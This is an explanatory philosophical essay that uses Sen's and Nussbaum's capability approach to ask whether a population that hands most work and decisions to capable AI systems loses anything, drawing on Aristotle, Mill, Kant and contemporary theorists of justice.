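# Capabilities and functionings in judging a humanity that stops using its abilities

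## The difference between being able to do something and doing it

The capability approach is a way of judging how well people live by what they are able to do and be. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen introduced it at the end of the 1970s, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum later built a theory of justice on it. It is best known for its use in the study of poverty. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*, the United Nations Development Programme has used it as an alternative to measures such as growth in income per head.

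A functioning is something a person actually does or is, such as voting, reading or being healthy. A capability is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning, whether or not the person takes it up. Robeyns and Byskov (2025), in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Capability Approach*, define functionings as capabilities that people have realised.

Most writers on capabilities and functionings worry about people who want to do something and cannot. The distinction also applies to a population that leaves most of its work and decisions to artificial intelligence while keeping the legal freedom to do all of it itself. Whether these people have lost anything depends on whether one counts what they are able to do or what they actually do, and on whether an opportunity still exists after years in which nobody took it. At the extreme, the loss might be an existential catastrophe,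 an event or process that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

### Why Sen looked past goods and satisfaction

In *Equality of What?*, a lecture at Stanford University, Sen (1979) asked what egalitarians should want people to have equal amounts of. One family of answers was utility, meaning pleasure or the satisfaction of desires. John Rawls had instead proposed primary goods, which any rational person presumably wants: liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect.

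Sen tested these theories on the case of a disabled man who gets less satisfaction from each unit of income than other people do. A utilitarian, who wants the largest possible total of satisfaction, would give him less money than others, because the money would produce more satisfaction elsewhere. A follower of Rawls would not adjust his share for the disability, since he holds the same primary goods as anyone else. Someone who wanted to equalise total satisfaction would help him if he were less satisfied than his neighbours, but not if a jolly disposition made him as contented as they are. In that case, none of the theories provides a reason to spend anything on his disability, even though he still cannot get about. Sen concluded that they all left out what a person is able to do, such as move around, meet nutritional needs, find clothing and shelter, and take part in the life of the community.

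Like the contented man, a population that AI serves well is likely to be contented, and it is also likely to be well supplied with goods. Anyone who measured only satisfaction or possessions would find nothing wrong, whatever had happened to people's abilities.

### A bicycle and a polling station

A bicycle is a good, while getting quickly to work is a functioning. Two people may own identical bicycles and still differ in how far they can travel. Basu and López-Calva (2002) conclude in *Functionings and Capabilities* that one can establish that someone owns a bicycle without knowing anything else about her, but may need to know a great deal to establish what she can do with it.

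Conversion factors are the features of a person or her surroundings that affect what she can do with a resource, such as a bicycle. The 2011 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* sorts them by where they come from. Physical condition and having learned to ride as a child are personal factors. Whether local custom allows women to cycle is a social factor, and decent roads are an environmental one. A skill is therefore a conversion factor just as a road surface is, and without either, the bicycle goes unused.

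A person's capability set consists of all the combinations of functionings open to her at one time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a poor single parent in a country with little public support, who could either hold a job with long hours and a long commute or stay at home and give her children proper care. She cannot do both, but an observer who considered each option separately would wrongly count her as free to do both.

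A person can have legal permission to vote without having the capability to vote. Suppose a citizen has the right to vote and nobody would stop her, but the nearest polling station is 200 kilometres away and she has no transport. Voting is only a formal option for her. Another citizen might live next door to the station but lack the real opportunity to vote because men in her district would beat her for it. A third lives nearby and faces no threat, but stays at home on election day because the candidates bore her, so she has the capability to vote without the functioning of voting.

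The three women look alike in the turnout figures. Basu and López-Calva give the example of a man who stayed in Poland and did not go to Florida. He may have preferred Poland or had no money, or the Americans may have refused him a visa. They conclude that an assessor needs to know at least two things about each person, the set of options she could choose from and the one she ended up with.

### Fasting and starving

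Sen (1985) illustrates this difference in *The Standard of Living* with two people who are starving and equally undernourished. One is very poor and has no alternative, while the other is religious and has chosen not to eat. Their functionings are identical as far as nourishment goes, but only the person who chose not to eat is fasting.

Sen used the term "refined functioning" for a functioning described together with the alternatives the person had. Eating nothing when there is food in the house is then a different functioning from eating nothing when there is none. He applied the same idea to whole ways of life. In his example, a person who can choose among ways of life A, B, C and D picks A. Later the other three become unavailable, and she goes on living as before. Sen gave most weight to the life actually led, but thought it "not absurd" to hold that her standard of living had fallen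 somewhat.

The distinction also applies to activities that people hand to a machine. One woman has software write her letters because she would rather be gardening, while her neighbour uses it because he can no longer compose a paragraph. Their letters may be equally good, and a survey of how often people write would count both as non-writers.

### Three meanings of being able

"Able" can still mean either having a skill or being in a position to use it. In *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum (2011) separates these meanings. Basic capabilities are the inborn faculties that make later training possible, such as a newborn's potential for speech. Internal capabilities are the trained skills and developed traits a person has, apart from outside conditions. Her examples are the sewing skill, learned political skill and new self-confidence of Vasanti, a woman in the Indian state of Gujarat. Combined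 capabilities are internal capabilities together with the social, political and economic conditions that let a person use them. Sen calls these simply "capabilities".

Robeyns (2014) complains in *Unpacking functionings and capabilities* that the word "basic" is confusing, because Sen and Nussbaum use it differently. Sen's basic capabilities are opportunities to do certain elementary things, like feeding oneself, and lacking them is a sign of poverty. Nussbaum uses the term for inborn potential, which Robeyns suggests might have been better called "inborn capabilities".

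A combined capability requires both an internal capability and the outside conditions for using it, and a society can fail to provide either. Nussbaum observes that many governments educate people well enough to criticise them and then punish the criticism, so people have the internal capability but not the outside conditions. Some Indian states have the reverse problem. Politics there is open to anyone who wants to take part, but the schools and clinics that would equip poor people to do so are terrible. Nussbaum warns that the line between internal and combined capabilities is not sharp, because people usually acquire a skill by exercising it and may lose it when they have no chance to use it.

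She takes the high level of political participation in Gujarat as evidence that the state has extended political capabilities to its people. She remarks in an aside that it is hard in practice to infer a capability from anything but the functioning, even though a person may be fully able to vote and choose not to.

### A population that has stopped

In a hypothetical country that has relied heavily on AI for decades, people are healthy, comfortable and at peace. AI systems diagnose their illnesses and plan their treatment, guide their journeys, write their letters and reports, and run public administration from tax assessment to planning permission. Delegation, the share of tasks that people hand to a machine, is nearly total in all these fields.

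No law in this country requires people to stop using their abilities. Medical schools still admit students, and graduates may practise. Elections take place on schedule, and any adult may vote or stand. Shops sell paper maps. But hardly anyone enrols, practises, votes or looks at a map, because the machines do the work well and with less bother. The case assumes that the machines do it well, so if something is wrong in this country, it comes from people having stopped doing these things, not from misdiagnosis or bad government.

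Disuse means not exercising an ability one has, so the word may not apply to people who have stopped using their abilities for so long that they might no longer have them. On paper, they resemble a citizen who lives beside the polling station and stays at home. But a medical school needs teachers who have treated patients, and a ballot is of limited use to voters who have never followed a public question. These people may have lost real opportunities without any change in the law, as a citizen would if the polling station moved 200 kilometres away. Nussbaum's inference from functioning to capability can't be used here, because there is almost no functioning to infer from.

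### Sen's formula, with AI in it

In 1985 Sen put the idea into symbols, and Basu and López-Calva lay out the steps. Let x stand for the goods a person has. Goods are of interest for their characteristics (bread has calories, a bicycle can carry someone), so a function c converts the goods into a list of characteristics, c(x). A further function f, the "utilization function", represents one way of turning those characteristics into doings and beings. What the person achieves, her functionings b, is then

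b = f(c(x))

She normally has some choice on both counts. Let X be the set of all the bundles of goods she could command, which Sen calls her entitlements, and let F be the set of all the ways of using goods that are feasible for her. Her capability set Q contains every result she could reach by taking some bundle from X and some way of using it from F:

Q = { f(c(x)) : f ∈ F, x ∈ X }

The life she leads is one point in Q. If she owns a bicycle but never learned to ride, the bicycle is in X, but F contains no way of turning it into transport, so Q contains no cycling.

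AI fits easily into Sen's formula, although he was not writing about it. An AI system is a resource that a person can command, so its arrival enlarges X. As long as F stays the same, a larger X can only add to Q. The economist Carmen Herrero, whose later model Basu and López-Calva also describe, adopts a very similar axiom, that if a person gets more goods, her capability set still contains everything it did before. On that assumption, a country that kept its old goods and added AI could not lose capability.

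However, the axiom holds for a given person with given powers, and disuse may change the person. If someone stops reading maps and forgets how, F loses one member and Q loses every point that depended on it, even though she still has the map. The formula doesn't include time, so to apply it to disuse one must add that the ways of using goods a person has next year depend partly on the ones she practiced this year. Only experiments and field studies can establish how strong that link is, and for which skills.

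A small example shows why the net effect is hard to judge. A woman has a paper map and can read it, so she can stay at home or find her own way across the city. She then gets a navigation system, which also lets her cross the city by following instructions. Some years later she can no longer read the map, so she again has two options, staying at home or following instructions.

Her final capability set is the same size as her first, but neither contains the other, and Basu and López-Calva identify this as the case where it is not obvious whose capability is larger. Counting the options does not settle the question because, as Sen points out, the extent of a person's freedom also depends on how good the alternatives are. Following instructions may be safer and may take her to districts she would never have attempted alone. An assessor who records only "getting across the city", without saying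 how, will find no change. The gain could easily be larger in medicine than in navigation, since people who would have died are alive to do other things, and it could be smaller in public administration. One therefore cannot use the formula to judge the whole country at once.

Two questions about the country remain, and they need different kinds of answer. The first is whether its people are worse off even if every one of them could still do the work. The second is whether they could still do it.

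If people who have stopped using their abilities could still use them, they are like the man who fasts. Sen and Nussbaum both hold that a government should secure people's opportunities and let them decide whether to use them, so there would seem to be little to object to. Nussbaum concedes, though, that capabilities would be "pointless and idle" if everyone slept through life. Measuring skills can't settle this disagreement, because it is about value. If the people could no longer use their abilities, they are closer to the starving woman, although they are well fed, because their comfortable life is the only one open to them. To find out which description fits, someone would have to test what they can do without the machine.

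## Whether to count what people can do, what they do, or both

Suppose that everyone in the country that has relied on AI for decades could still do the work themselves. Doctors could still diagnose, voters could still follow a public question, and anyone could cross the city with a paper map. They have kept these capabilities but don't use them. Real people may not keep their skills so well, but supposing that they do isolates the question of whether anything is wrong if people no longer do things they still can.

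If people keep their abilities but stop using them, a judge who counts only capabilities has to conclude that nothing has been lost. A judge who counts only functionings will see that people have almost stopped diagnosing, voting and planning, and will want to know what they do instead. Philosophers have given good reasons for counting each, but some of the most famous don't apply when people still have the abilities.

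### The liberal argument for counting options

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sen and Nussbaum usually defend capabilities on liberal grounds. People disagree about how to live. A judge who counts functionings has to decide whether a year of prayer is worth more than a year of football, and a government that adopts this measure has a reason to steer people towards whichever scores higher. A judge who counts capabilities can value the opportunity to do either and let people rank the two for themselves.

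In *The Central Capabilities*, the second chapter of *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum (2011) sees "a huge moral difference" between, for example, promoting health and promoting the capability to be healthy, because a government that promotes the capability respects the way of life a person has chosen. Nussbaum (2003) had already said in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* that she and Sen designed the language of capabilities to leave room for choice.

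Nussbaum did not always put the point so strongly, as Crocker (2008) shows in *Evaluating Functionings and Capabilities*. In her essays of the late 1980s and early 1990s, she wanted legislators to promote the capability to live a rich and fully human life, and she listed what such a life contains. Because critics might call this paternalist, she kept the items general and asked governments to provide only capabilities, leaving people free to choose a life that was not flourishing. Later she presented the list as one that people with very different ideas of a good life could endorse for political purposes. In both versions, people who let machines look after them for decades may be failing to flourish, but their government should not correct them.

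Nussbaum makes an exception for respect, so she counts at least one functioning directly. Suppose the United States government gave every citizen a penny and then humiliated anyone who did not pay it back. All citizens would have the capability to be respected, at a trivial price, but Nussbaum finds the scheme unacceptable because a government must actually treat people with respect.

Counting options also leaves people responsible for what they do with them. If two people have the same real opportunities and one doesn't use hers, an egalitarian who cares about responsibility will not think she has a claim on the other. Philosophers disagree about whether to build this principle into the capability approach, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that it may be too hard to apply in practice because it requires so much information. If the principle holds, a doctor in the country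 who could have kept practising but took up gardening cannot demand compensation for no longer being a doctor.

But both arguments are about what people may demand of each other and of their governments. They do not show that a life goes equally well whatever a person does with her opportunities. One can think that the state should never force anybody to play the piano, and also think that something is missing from the life of a gifted pianist who never plays. Nussbaum's theory of justice is not meant to assess the whole quality of life in a society, because she wants people with different values to be able to accept it. Even if the country's government has not wronged its citizens according to her theory, that would not show that they live well.

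When Sen assesses how well people live, he gives most weight to the lives they actually lead. To show that unused options also matter, he needs the further claim that freedom has a value of its own.

### Losing three options out of four

Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, contrasts that claim with the usual practice in economics. Economists describe a consumer's opportunities by her budget set, which contains every bundle of goods she can afford at current prices, but they value the whole set by the one bundle she picks. Under standard theory, she would be exactly as well off if all the other bundles disappeared.

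Sen's name for this method, in other writings, is elementary evaluation. If S is a set of options, x is the option the person takes, and v(x) is the value of that option, then the value of the whole set is

V(S) = v(x)

A woman in the country can spend her year gardening while AI systems handle her affairs, sitting on the town's planning committee, working as a land surveyor, or copying out the telephone directory. She has gardened for twenty years. Suppose gardening is worth 10 to her, the committee 8, surveying 6 and the directory 0. The government then abolishes the committee, bars humans from surveying and confiscates the directories, and she goes on gardening.

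The table compares elementary evaluation with counting her options and with a mixed method, which takes the value of what she does and adds a tenth of the value of each option she turns down. The figures and the weight of one tenth are invented.

| What she loses | Number of options left | Elementary evaluation | Mixed method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 10 | 11.4 |
| Committee, surveying and directory | 1 | 10 | 10 |
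| Directory only | 3 | 10 | 11.4 |
| Gardening only | 3 | 8 | 8.6 |

Elementary evaluation gives 10 both before and after she loses three options, so by that method she has lost nothing, though by the other two she has. But a simple count treats losing the garden as equal to losing the directory, which is absurd, so Sen takes the quality of options into account. In his example, options x, y and z are ranked from best to worst. A choice between x and z is better than a choice between y and z. Having only x is also better than having only y, although neither leaves any choice.

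The gardener may seem to have lost something because she might have wanted her other options later. She could tire of gardening, or her knees could give out. An economist can count the value of options she might use one day without believing that freedom has any value of its own, so this kind of loss does not support Sen. To test Sen's claim, we have to assume that she would have gardened every year until she died. On that assumption the case for a loss is weaker, though it does not seem to disappear. Nobody could safely assume this about the people of a real country, so even those who care only about results have a reason to mind when options vanish.

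Sen also separates three questions that economists tend to treat as one: how free a person is, how much her freedom matters to her well-being, and how much it matters to the good of society. A person's freedom can change even when her choice doesn't. A defender of elementary evaluation can admit that the gardener is less free than she was, but he must maintain that this makes no difference to how well she lives.

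Both sides of the dispute include thinkers from the left and the right. By Sen's account, Milton Friedman defended the freedom to choose mainly because it is so productive, and the socialist economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner similarly justified individual freedoms by their effect on the allocation of resources. James Buchanan, an economist of the free-market right, agreed with Karl Marx that freedom matters for its own sake. Nussbaum also holds this view. She writes that "options are freedoms, and freedom has intrinsic value," and explicitly rejects valuing a set of options by the best use a person can make of it.

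Sen supports this view by suggesting that choosing may itself be an important functioning. He credits Aristotle with the thought that animals act voluntarily but only human beings choose. In *Functioning and Capability*, Crocker uses a meal to illustrate Sen's position, in which choosing to eat, eating, enjoying the food, digesting it, being nourished and having the energy to work afterwards are all distinct functionings. Nussbaum treats choosing as the voluntary side of whatever a person intentionally does, not as a functioning by itself.

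If Sen is right, his reason for valuing options can also count against the country. The gardener who considers the committee every January and turns it down is choosing. Her neighbour has the same capability set, but he hardly chooses, because he lets an AI system plan his year and never looks at the alternatives. The people of the country leave decisions as well as work to machines, so they could keep every option and still lose most of the choosing that was supposed to make options valuable.

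### Aristotle, Mill and Kant on unused powers

In the *Nicomachean Ethics* (book I, chapter 8), Aristotle thinks it makes a great difference whether the chief good consists in possessing virtue or in using it. A man can possess a virtue and get no good from it, for example if he is asleep, but he cannot exercise it without acting. Aristotle compares this to the Olympic Games, where only people who compete can win the crown, even if someone in the stands could beat every wrestler on the field.

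This argument applies even when abilities are intact, since the sleeper still has his virtue and the spectator still has his strength. But it concerns excellences of character and intellect, such as courage, justice and practical wisdom, and a person can be wise without being able to read a map. Basu and López-Calva take Aristotle's good life to require the exercise of choice and reason, beyond the nutrition and growth that humans share with animals. An Aristotelian could accept without regret that the country had handed over its navigation and most of its paperwork, yet object strongly if people stopped deciding public questions. Even then, the inhabitants could exercise some virtues by being generous to their friends, fair to their children and brave when they fell ill.

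In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagined automatons in human form that built houses, grew corn, fought battles, tried cases and even said prayers. He thought it would be a considerable loss to exchange even the imperfect men and women of his own day for them. The passage only partly fits the country, because Mill's automatons replace people, whereas the country's people are still there and spend their time gardening.

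Mill also argued that mental and moral powers, like muscles, improve only through use. This gives people a reason to practise if disuse would weaken them, but in the case supposed here nobody in the country has weakened. His view that it matters what kind of people we are, as well as what gets done, still applies. Mill wrote that a man who lets the world choose his plan of life for him needs only the ape's faculty of imitation. He judged a life by what the person did with his faculties, yet he opposed nearly all attempts to force people to live better and judged laws by how much liberty they left. These positions are consistent, so someone can accept the liberal argument about governments without concluding that disuse is harmless.

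In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a comfortable man who would rather enjoy himself than cultivate a useful talent. Kant grants that nature would carry on if a whole people let their talents rust in this way. But he thinks no rational being could will this, because a rational being necessarily wants to develop his capacities, which serve him for all sorts of possible purposes. This is a reason to have capacities ready for use, and people who stop using their abilities but keep them intact already meet that aim. Kant's argument is usually quoted against idleness, but here it favours counting capabilities.

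The philosopher Richard Arneson is a perfectionist, meaning he thinks some ways of living are better for a person than others, whether or not she agrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites him for a perfectionist reading of Sen's phrase about the lives people "have reason to value". On this reading, a person has reason to value an activity simply because it is valuable, even if she does not value it herself. According to Nussbaum, Arneson would also let governments use their power to make people take up healthy habits. She says that she and Sen disagree with him because they value choice so highly.

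A perfectionist can find a loss in the country without claiming that skills are fading, even if the inhabitants are contented and chose to stop. But he has to look at everything they do. If they have given up assessing taxes and taken up music and friendship, he may well conclude that they live better than their grandparents.

### The society that sleeps

Nussbaum accepts part of the case for activity. She writes that the capabilities of people who slept all through life would be "pointless and idle", and that it would seem odd to call their society good because it had given them lots of capabilities. She adds that functioning gives capability its end-point only in this limited way.

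Nussbaum briefly concedes that a sleeping society would not be an excellent one, however large its capability set. If capabilities had their full value whether or not anyone used them, a large enough set would make such a society excellent. At least some of the value of having an ability must therefore depend on someone doing something.

Taken literally, though, the concession covers only people who do nothing at all. The people of the country fall in love, bring up children, play cards, quarrel and lie in the sun. Nussbaum says that functionings need not be especially active, and gives enjoying good health and lying peacefully in the grass as examples. (Whether people exercise any ability of their own when a machine keeps them healthy is a separate question.) Her list of central capabilities, which Crocker reproduces, includes being able to love, to play and to enjoy the company of others,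 as well as being able to take part in political choices. By that standard, the people of the country still exercise several central capabilities.

Applying the concession to each ability separately would condemn every human life, because everyone leaves some abilities unused. Nobody in the country has diagnosed an illness for decades, so by this argument the ability to diagnose is as idle as it would be if the people who had it had been asleep. But a woman who could have been a dentist, a bus driver or a cellist, and who became a dentist, has not wasted her other two abilities. The careers she turned down were still of some use to her, because they made dentistry something she chose.

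In an ordinary society, however, people who don't drive, diagnose or govern can rely on others who do. In the country, almost nobody does these things. The loss looks worst for practical reason, which ought to shape all the other activities. Crocker quotes a passage in which Nussbaum calls a really human life one "shaped throughout by these human powers of practical reason and sociability" and contrasts it with the life of a flock or herd, which the world pushes around. Social life is thriving in the country. But Nussbaum's list describes practical reason as being able to form a conception of the good and to reflect critically on the planning of one's life, and people who leave their decisions to AI systems do rather little of either.

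So how far the concession applies depends on what people have handed over. A woman who has software write her letters but decides for herself what to do with the afternoon is nothing like the sleepers. She is a good deal more like them if the software also plans her afternoon and her next ten years, even though she is awake. How much more is a matter of judgement that Nussbaum's text does not settle.

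### Describing what people do by what they could have done

There is a strong case for counting both capabilities and functionings, because a judge who counts only one will miss large differences. Fasting and starving look the same if only functionings count, because both go without food. A judge who counted only capabilities would rate a sleeping society the same as one that is awake, as long as the sleepers could get up.

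The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another reason, from Kaushik Basu, why a judge has to look at what people did as well as what they could do. Two spouses may each be able to hold a demanding job, but if they have small children, at most one of them can actually do it. Each spouse's capability depends on the other not using theirs, so a list of what each of them could do overstates what they could do together.

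Sen's refined functionings put both kinds of information into one description. Sen writes x/S for choosing x from the set S. If S shrinks to a smaller set T and the person still picks x, her choice has the same name as before, but it is now x/T, which is a different thing to do. The value of a capability set can then be

V(S) = v(x/S)

This looks like elementary evaluation, since the judge values the set by the option taken, but the description of that option now includes the alternatives. In the gardener's case, the elementary figure stayed at 10 because "gardening" meant the same thing before and after the government acted. "Gardening when she could have sat on the committee" and "gardening when there is nothing else to do" can have different values.

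People care whether they are fasting or simply have no food, so the distinction is more than notation. The man who fasts may prefer fasting to eating normally, and much prefer eating normally to having no food. If his food disappears, he can no longer choose to eat or to fast. Sen concludes that losing an option can leave someone worse off even if they never wanted to take it.

He gives himself as another example. He might choose *The Times* over other newspapers, and over reading no newspaper. But if the government insisted that everyone read only *The Times*, he might choose a different paper, and if it banned that one too, he might read none. This breaks one of the most common rules of rational choice in economics, that an option chosen from a large set should also be chosen from any smaller set that contains it. His choice isn't irrational, though, because reading *The Times* under orders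 is different from choosing to read it. Similarly, the woman who is happy to let software write her letters might start writing them by hand if the government made the software compulsory.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Marc Fleurbaey, an economist who objects to counting only capabilities, has proposed refined functionings as the measure for a theory of justice. A refined functioning is what a person achieves, described together with the alternatives they had. One advantage is that a judge can still look at what people achieve and also count the exercise of choice where it matters. But a refined functioning is as hard to observe as a capability, because the judge has to find out what else the person could have done.

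Knowing that people have alternatives also doesn't tell the judge how much those alternatives matter. Being able to eat makes fasting very different from starving, but having a telephone directory at hand hardly makes gardening better. And however many alternatives people have, the judge still has to value what they actually do, even if everyone in a society chooses to sleep all through life with every other option open to them.

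### Paternalism and fetishism

Carter (2014), in *Is the Capability Approach Paternalist?*, thinks that writers on capabilities have wavered between several accounts of how functionings and capabilities relate. He attributes this to two motives: opposing paternalism pulls them towards capabilities, while opposing fetishism pulls them towards functionings.

Basu and López-Calva use the word "fetishism", in the sense of treating a means as if it were an end, for Sen's complaint about Rawls's primary goods. It would be embarrassing to make that complaint and then highly value opportunities that nobody takes. A judge who admired the country's medical schools and elections for their own sake, even though the lecture halls were empty and the ballot papers blank, would be open to much the same charge.

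Carter's solution is that freedom has a "non-specific" value, one that does not depend on what the options are. He argues that only this view would remove every trace of paternalism from the capability approach, and that nothing in the approach forces its supporters to reject it. He has found a real difficulty for Sen. If the extent of a person's freedom depends on how good her options are, someone has to grade them, and whoever grades them partly decides how people should live.

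But non-specific value alone cannot explain why it would be worse for the country to lose its elections than its telephone directories. To explain that, a judge has to consider the particular value of governing oneself, which means grading options again. This is less worrying for a judge than for a government, because a judge has no power to make anyone vote. Much of the conflict Carter describes comes from using one measure both to assess lives and to guide the state. A judge can say that people would live better if they took more part in their own affairs, and leave open whether anyone may make them do it.

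### How the country fares

The country does very well if we count only capabilities. Under the supposition, its people can do everything their grandparents could, and AI has given them more options. They have the freedom that Marx and Engels promised in a passage Sen quotes with approval, in which a man can hunt in the morning, fish in the afternoon, rear cattle in the evening and criticise after dinner, without ever becoming a hunter, fisherman, shepherd or critic. But the man in the passage does all four, while hardly anyone in the country does any of them.

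The result is mixed if we count only functionings. People are healthy and have time for their families, but they have more or less stopped healing, planning and governing. A judge who follows Aristotle will object to the loss of governing and accept the other losses, while a judge who cares mostly about health and company will approve of the exchange. Counting only functionings has a serious fault, because neither judge would change his verdict if the government closed the medical schools and cancelled the elections, as long as people's days stayed the same.

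A judge who counts both what people can do and what they do has to weigh gains against losses, as with the paper map and the navigation system, and may find no overall ranking. Sen would rather give no ranking than a false one: "There is no great failure in the inability to babble." The judge can still report that the country's people are healthier than their grandparents and have more options, but use their own judgement much less. As long as people keep their abilities, he has little objection to their using machines to write letters and find the way, but he can object strongly if they leave public questions to machines.

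His verdict would change if people lost these abilities, but he would have to look for the loss, because their daily lives would look the same.

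## Deciding which abilities matter and how to describe them

A judge could list lost abilities in the country indefinitely. Hardly anyone there can shoe a horse, tap out Morse code or find a square root by hand, but few people today can either. Adam Smith wrote that a lack of education leaves people "mutilated and deformed" in an essential part of their character. Nussbaum imagines a child whom nobody taught to whistle "Yankee Doodle Dandy" while standing on her head. Human nature probably equips her to learn the trick, but nobody would call her mutilated or deformed for lacking it, because it is not very important.

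Losing an ability is not necessarily a loss that matters, and it can be an improvement. Nussbaum imagines a child whose upbringing has left her capacity for cruelty undeveloped, and Ratti and Graves (2025) observe in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* that being able to become a hitman does nothing for human flourishing.

Suppose the country's people really have lost five abilities: doing long division, finding their way, diagnosing illness, planning their lives and taking part in government. A judge who thinks all five matter will report a disaster, while one who cares only about health and comfort will report no loss. The judgment also depends on how each ability is described. For example, if "finding one's way" means arriving at the right place, nobody has lost that ability.

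A judge who counts every ability must still decide how much each one matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers, including Carter, hold that every capability is relevant to justice. On that view, even upside-down whistling counts for something. The judge also cannot exclude trivial abilities permanently, because they may become important. Being able to choose between two equally good brands of washing liquid hardly matters, but it would matter if one brand turned out to damage people's health.

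### Ten capabilities, or no list in advance

Nussbaum gives a list of ten central capabilities:

1. life
2. bodily health
3. bodily integrity, which includes moving freely from place to place
4. senses, imagination and thought
5. emotions
6. practical reason
7. affiliation, meaning life with other people and the social bases of self-respect
8. concern for other species
9. play
10. control over one's environment, both political and material

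She thinks a decent government must secure at least a threshold level of all ten for every citizen. An ability belongs on the list if a life without the freedom to exercise it would not be worthy of human dignity. She admits that dignity is vague and that appealing to it settles nothing by itself, so anyone who proposes an item has to show how it bears on the others. To defend play, for instance, she points to women who do a day's paid work and then all the housework, which leaves them little chance of friendship, politics or good health. She adds that play is "partly constitutive" of a worthwhile life as well as useful for other things. The list is a proposal, and anyone may argue for removing an item.

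Nussbaum also denies that a nation can make up for a shortage of one central capability by supplying more of another. If she is right, longer and healthier lives cannot compensate the country's people for losing control over their government. A judge who added up the gains and losses could decide that the people were better off overall.

Sen (2004), in *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason*, warns against a "fixed and final" list of capabilities. Because people assess capabilities for many purposes, from measuring poverty to defending human rights, he wants them to choose and weigh the relevant ones by public discussion each time. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he has never explained in detail how this should work. Nussbaum finds his reluctance to fix a list reasonable when he is only comparing how well people live. She is less sure that it is wise in a theory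 of justice, which has to treat some capabilities as more important than others. Jansson (2016), in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'*, argues that even Sen's procedure cannot avoid assumptions about what is good for people.

Sen's method is hard to apply in the country because the people who would have to hold the discussion have left public questions to machines. They might let an AI system draft their conclusions, or strike political participation off the list because none of them remembers taking part in politics. Sen would not accept just any outcome, since he wants values to survive scrutiny, but that requires someone who is able to scrutinise them. His method therefore gives special importance to the abilities to think about how to live and to deliberate with others, because people who lose them can no longer decide which other abilities matter.

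The two methods may differ less in their results than in principle. Robeyns agrees with Sen on procedure, and she worked with a diverse group of collaborators on a list for measuring gender inequality. An account of her work from Pomona College describes the list as quite similar to Nussbaum's.

### What equal citizens and free agents need

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks people are entitled to whatever capabilities they need to escape oppressive relationships and to function as equal citizens of a democratic state. By this standard, society owes schooling to someone who cannot read, because she is at a disadvantage as a citizen, but it doesn't owe lessons to a poor card player, because playing badly doesn't make her anyone's inferior.

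This test is harder to apply when everyone loses the same ability. If only one person in a town can't follow a public question, her neighbours can take advantage of her, but if nobody can follow it, no citizen has that advantage over another. Even an equally ignorant population fails Anderson's test, though, because citizens of a democratic state have to be able to govern it. Whoever controls the machines may also have power over them.

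Rutger Claassen, a philosopher at Utrecht University, offers another option in *An Agency-based Capability Theory of Justice*. Critics complain that Nussbaum's list commits everyone to one view of the good life and that Sen's method is all procedure, and Claassen tries to avoid both faults. He thinks of people as participants in social practices, such as professions and religions, that have their own roles and rules. By his definition, quoted in Liberal Currents' *The Capabilities Approach and the Problem of Perfectionism*, people have "navigational agency" if they can decide for themselves which practices to enter and leave, and can settle conflicts between their practices on their own terms. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of his book *Capabilities in a Just Society*, they should also have a fair chance to reform a practice. The capabilities that matter are those people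 need for this kind of agency, such as education, civil liberties, basic health, housing and political participation.

A man in the country sings in a choir and looks after his grandchildren because an AI system arranged his week that way. He takes part in two practices, but he does not navigate between them. (Navigating in the ordinary sense matters much less to Claassen, since people can change careers without being able to read a map.)

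Claassen's narrow criterion keeps items such as state-funded ski passes off the list, but it may leave out too much. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that we sometimes care about suffering whether or not it affects anyone's agency. The reviewer also worries that autonomous people might have few valuable opportunities to choose from. For example, the country's people could be completely free to move between practices even after humans had stopped doing medicine and surveying.

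The table applies the four methods to the five abilities.

| Ability | Nussbaum's ten capabilities | Sen's public reasoning | Anderson's equal citizenship | Claassen's navigational agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long division | Only as part of basic mathematical training | Open to discussion | Only if citizens need it for work or politics | Only as part of an adequate education |
| Finding one's way | Free movement counts, by any method | Open to discussion | Access to public places counts, by any method | Matters only where people need it to enter or leave a practice |
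| Diagnosing illness | Good health counts, whoever diagnoses | Open to discussion | Access to medical care counts | Basic health counts |
| Planning one's life | Counts, as practical reason | Counts, because the discussion depends on it | Counts, because citizens must think for themselves | Counts, as the core of the theory |
| Taking part in government | Counts, as political control | Counts, because the discussion depends on it | Counts, as part of citizenship | Counts, as a political capability |

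All four methods protect the abilities to plan one's life and take part in government. Their agreement is some evidence that these abilities matter, but all four are liberal theories whose supporters valued choice from the start. A hedonist or a religious believer who values obedience above self-direction could reject all four.

The methods differ most over long division, finding one's way and diagnosis. Sen's method could protect any of these if people had good reasons for wanting to keep it. For example, a community might decide after proper discussion that it wanted human doctors. Under Anderson's test, the claim to arithmetic depends on what other people do with it, so it could lapse once neither jobs nor public debate required it. Nussbaum would keep basic mathematical training, but she does not mention long division, and a school could presumably teach numbers some other way.

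### Getting there and finding the way

AI makes people better able to get where they want, but it may make them less able to find the way. Both phrases can describe the same trip across a city. "Getting where one wants" describes the ability by its result, which a person can achieve by following instructions or sitting in a driverless car, while "finding the way" describes it by an activity that the passenger isn't doing.

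The way an ability is described can reverse the verdict on it. According to Communications of the ACM, doctors who routinely used AI to spot precancerous growths during colonoscopies did worse without it, with a detection rate of 22.4% instead of 28.4%. But in *Will AI stretch our minds—or stunt them?*, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah discusses such losses alongside pooled data from 24,000 patients, in which AI assistance raised detection by roughly 20%. Doctors with AI are therefore better at getting growths detected, although they may be worse at finding them unaided.

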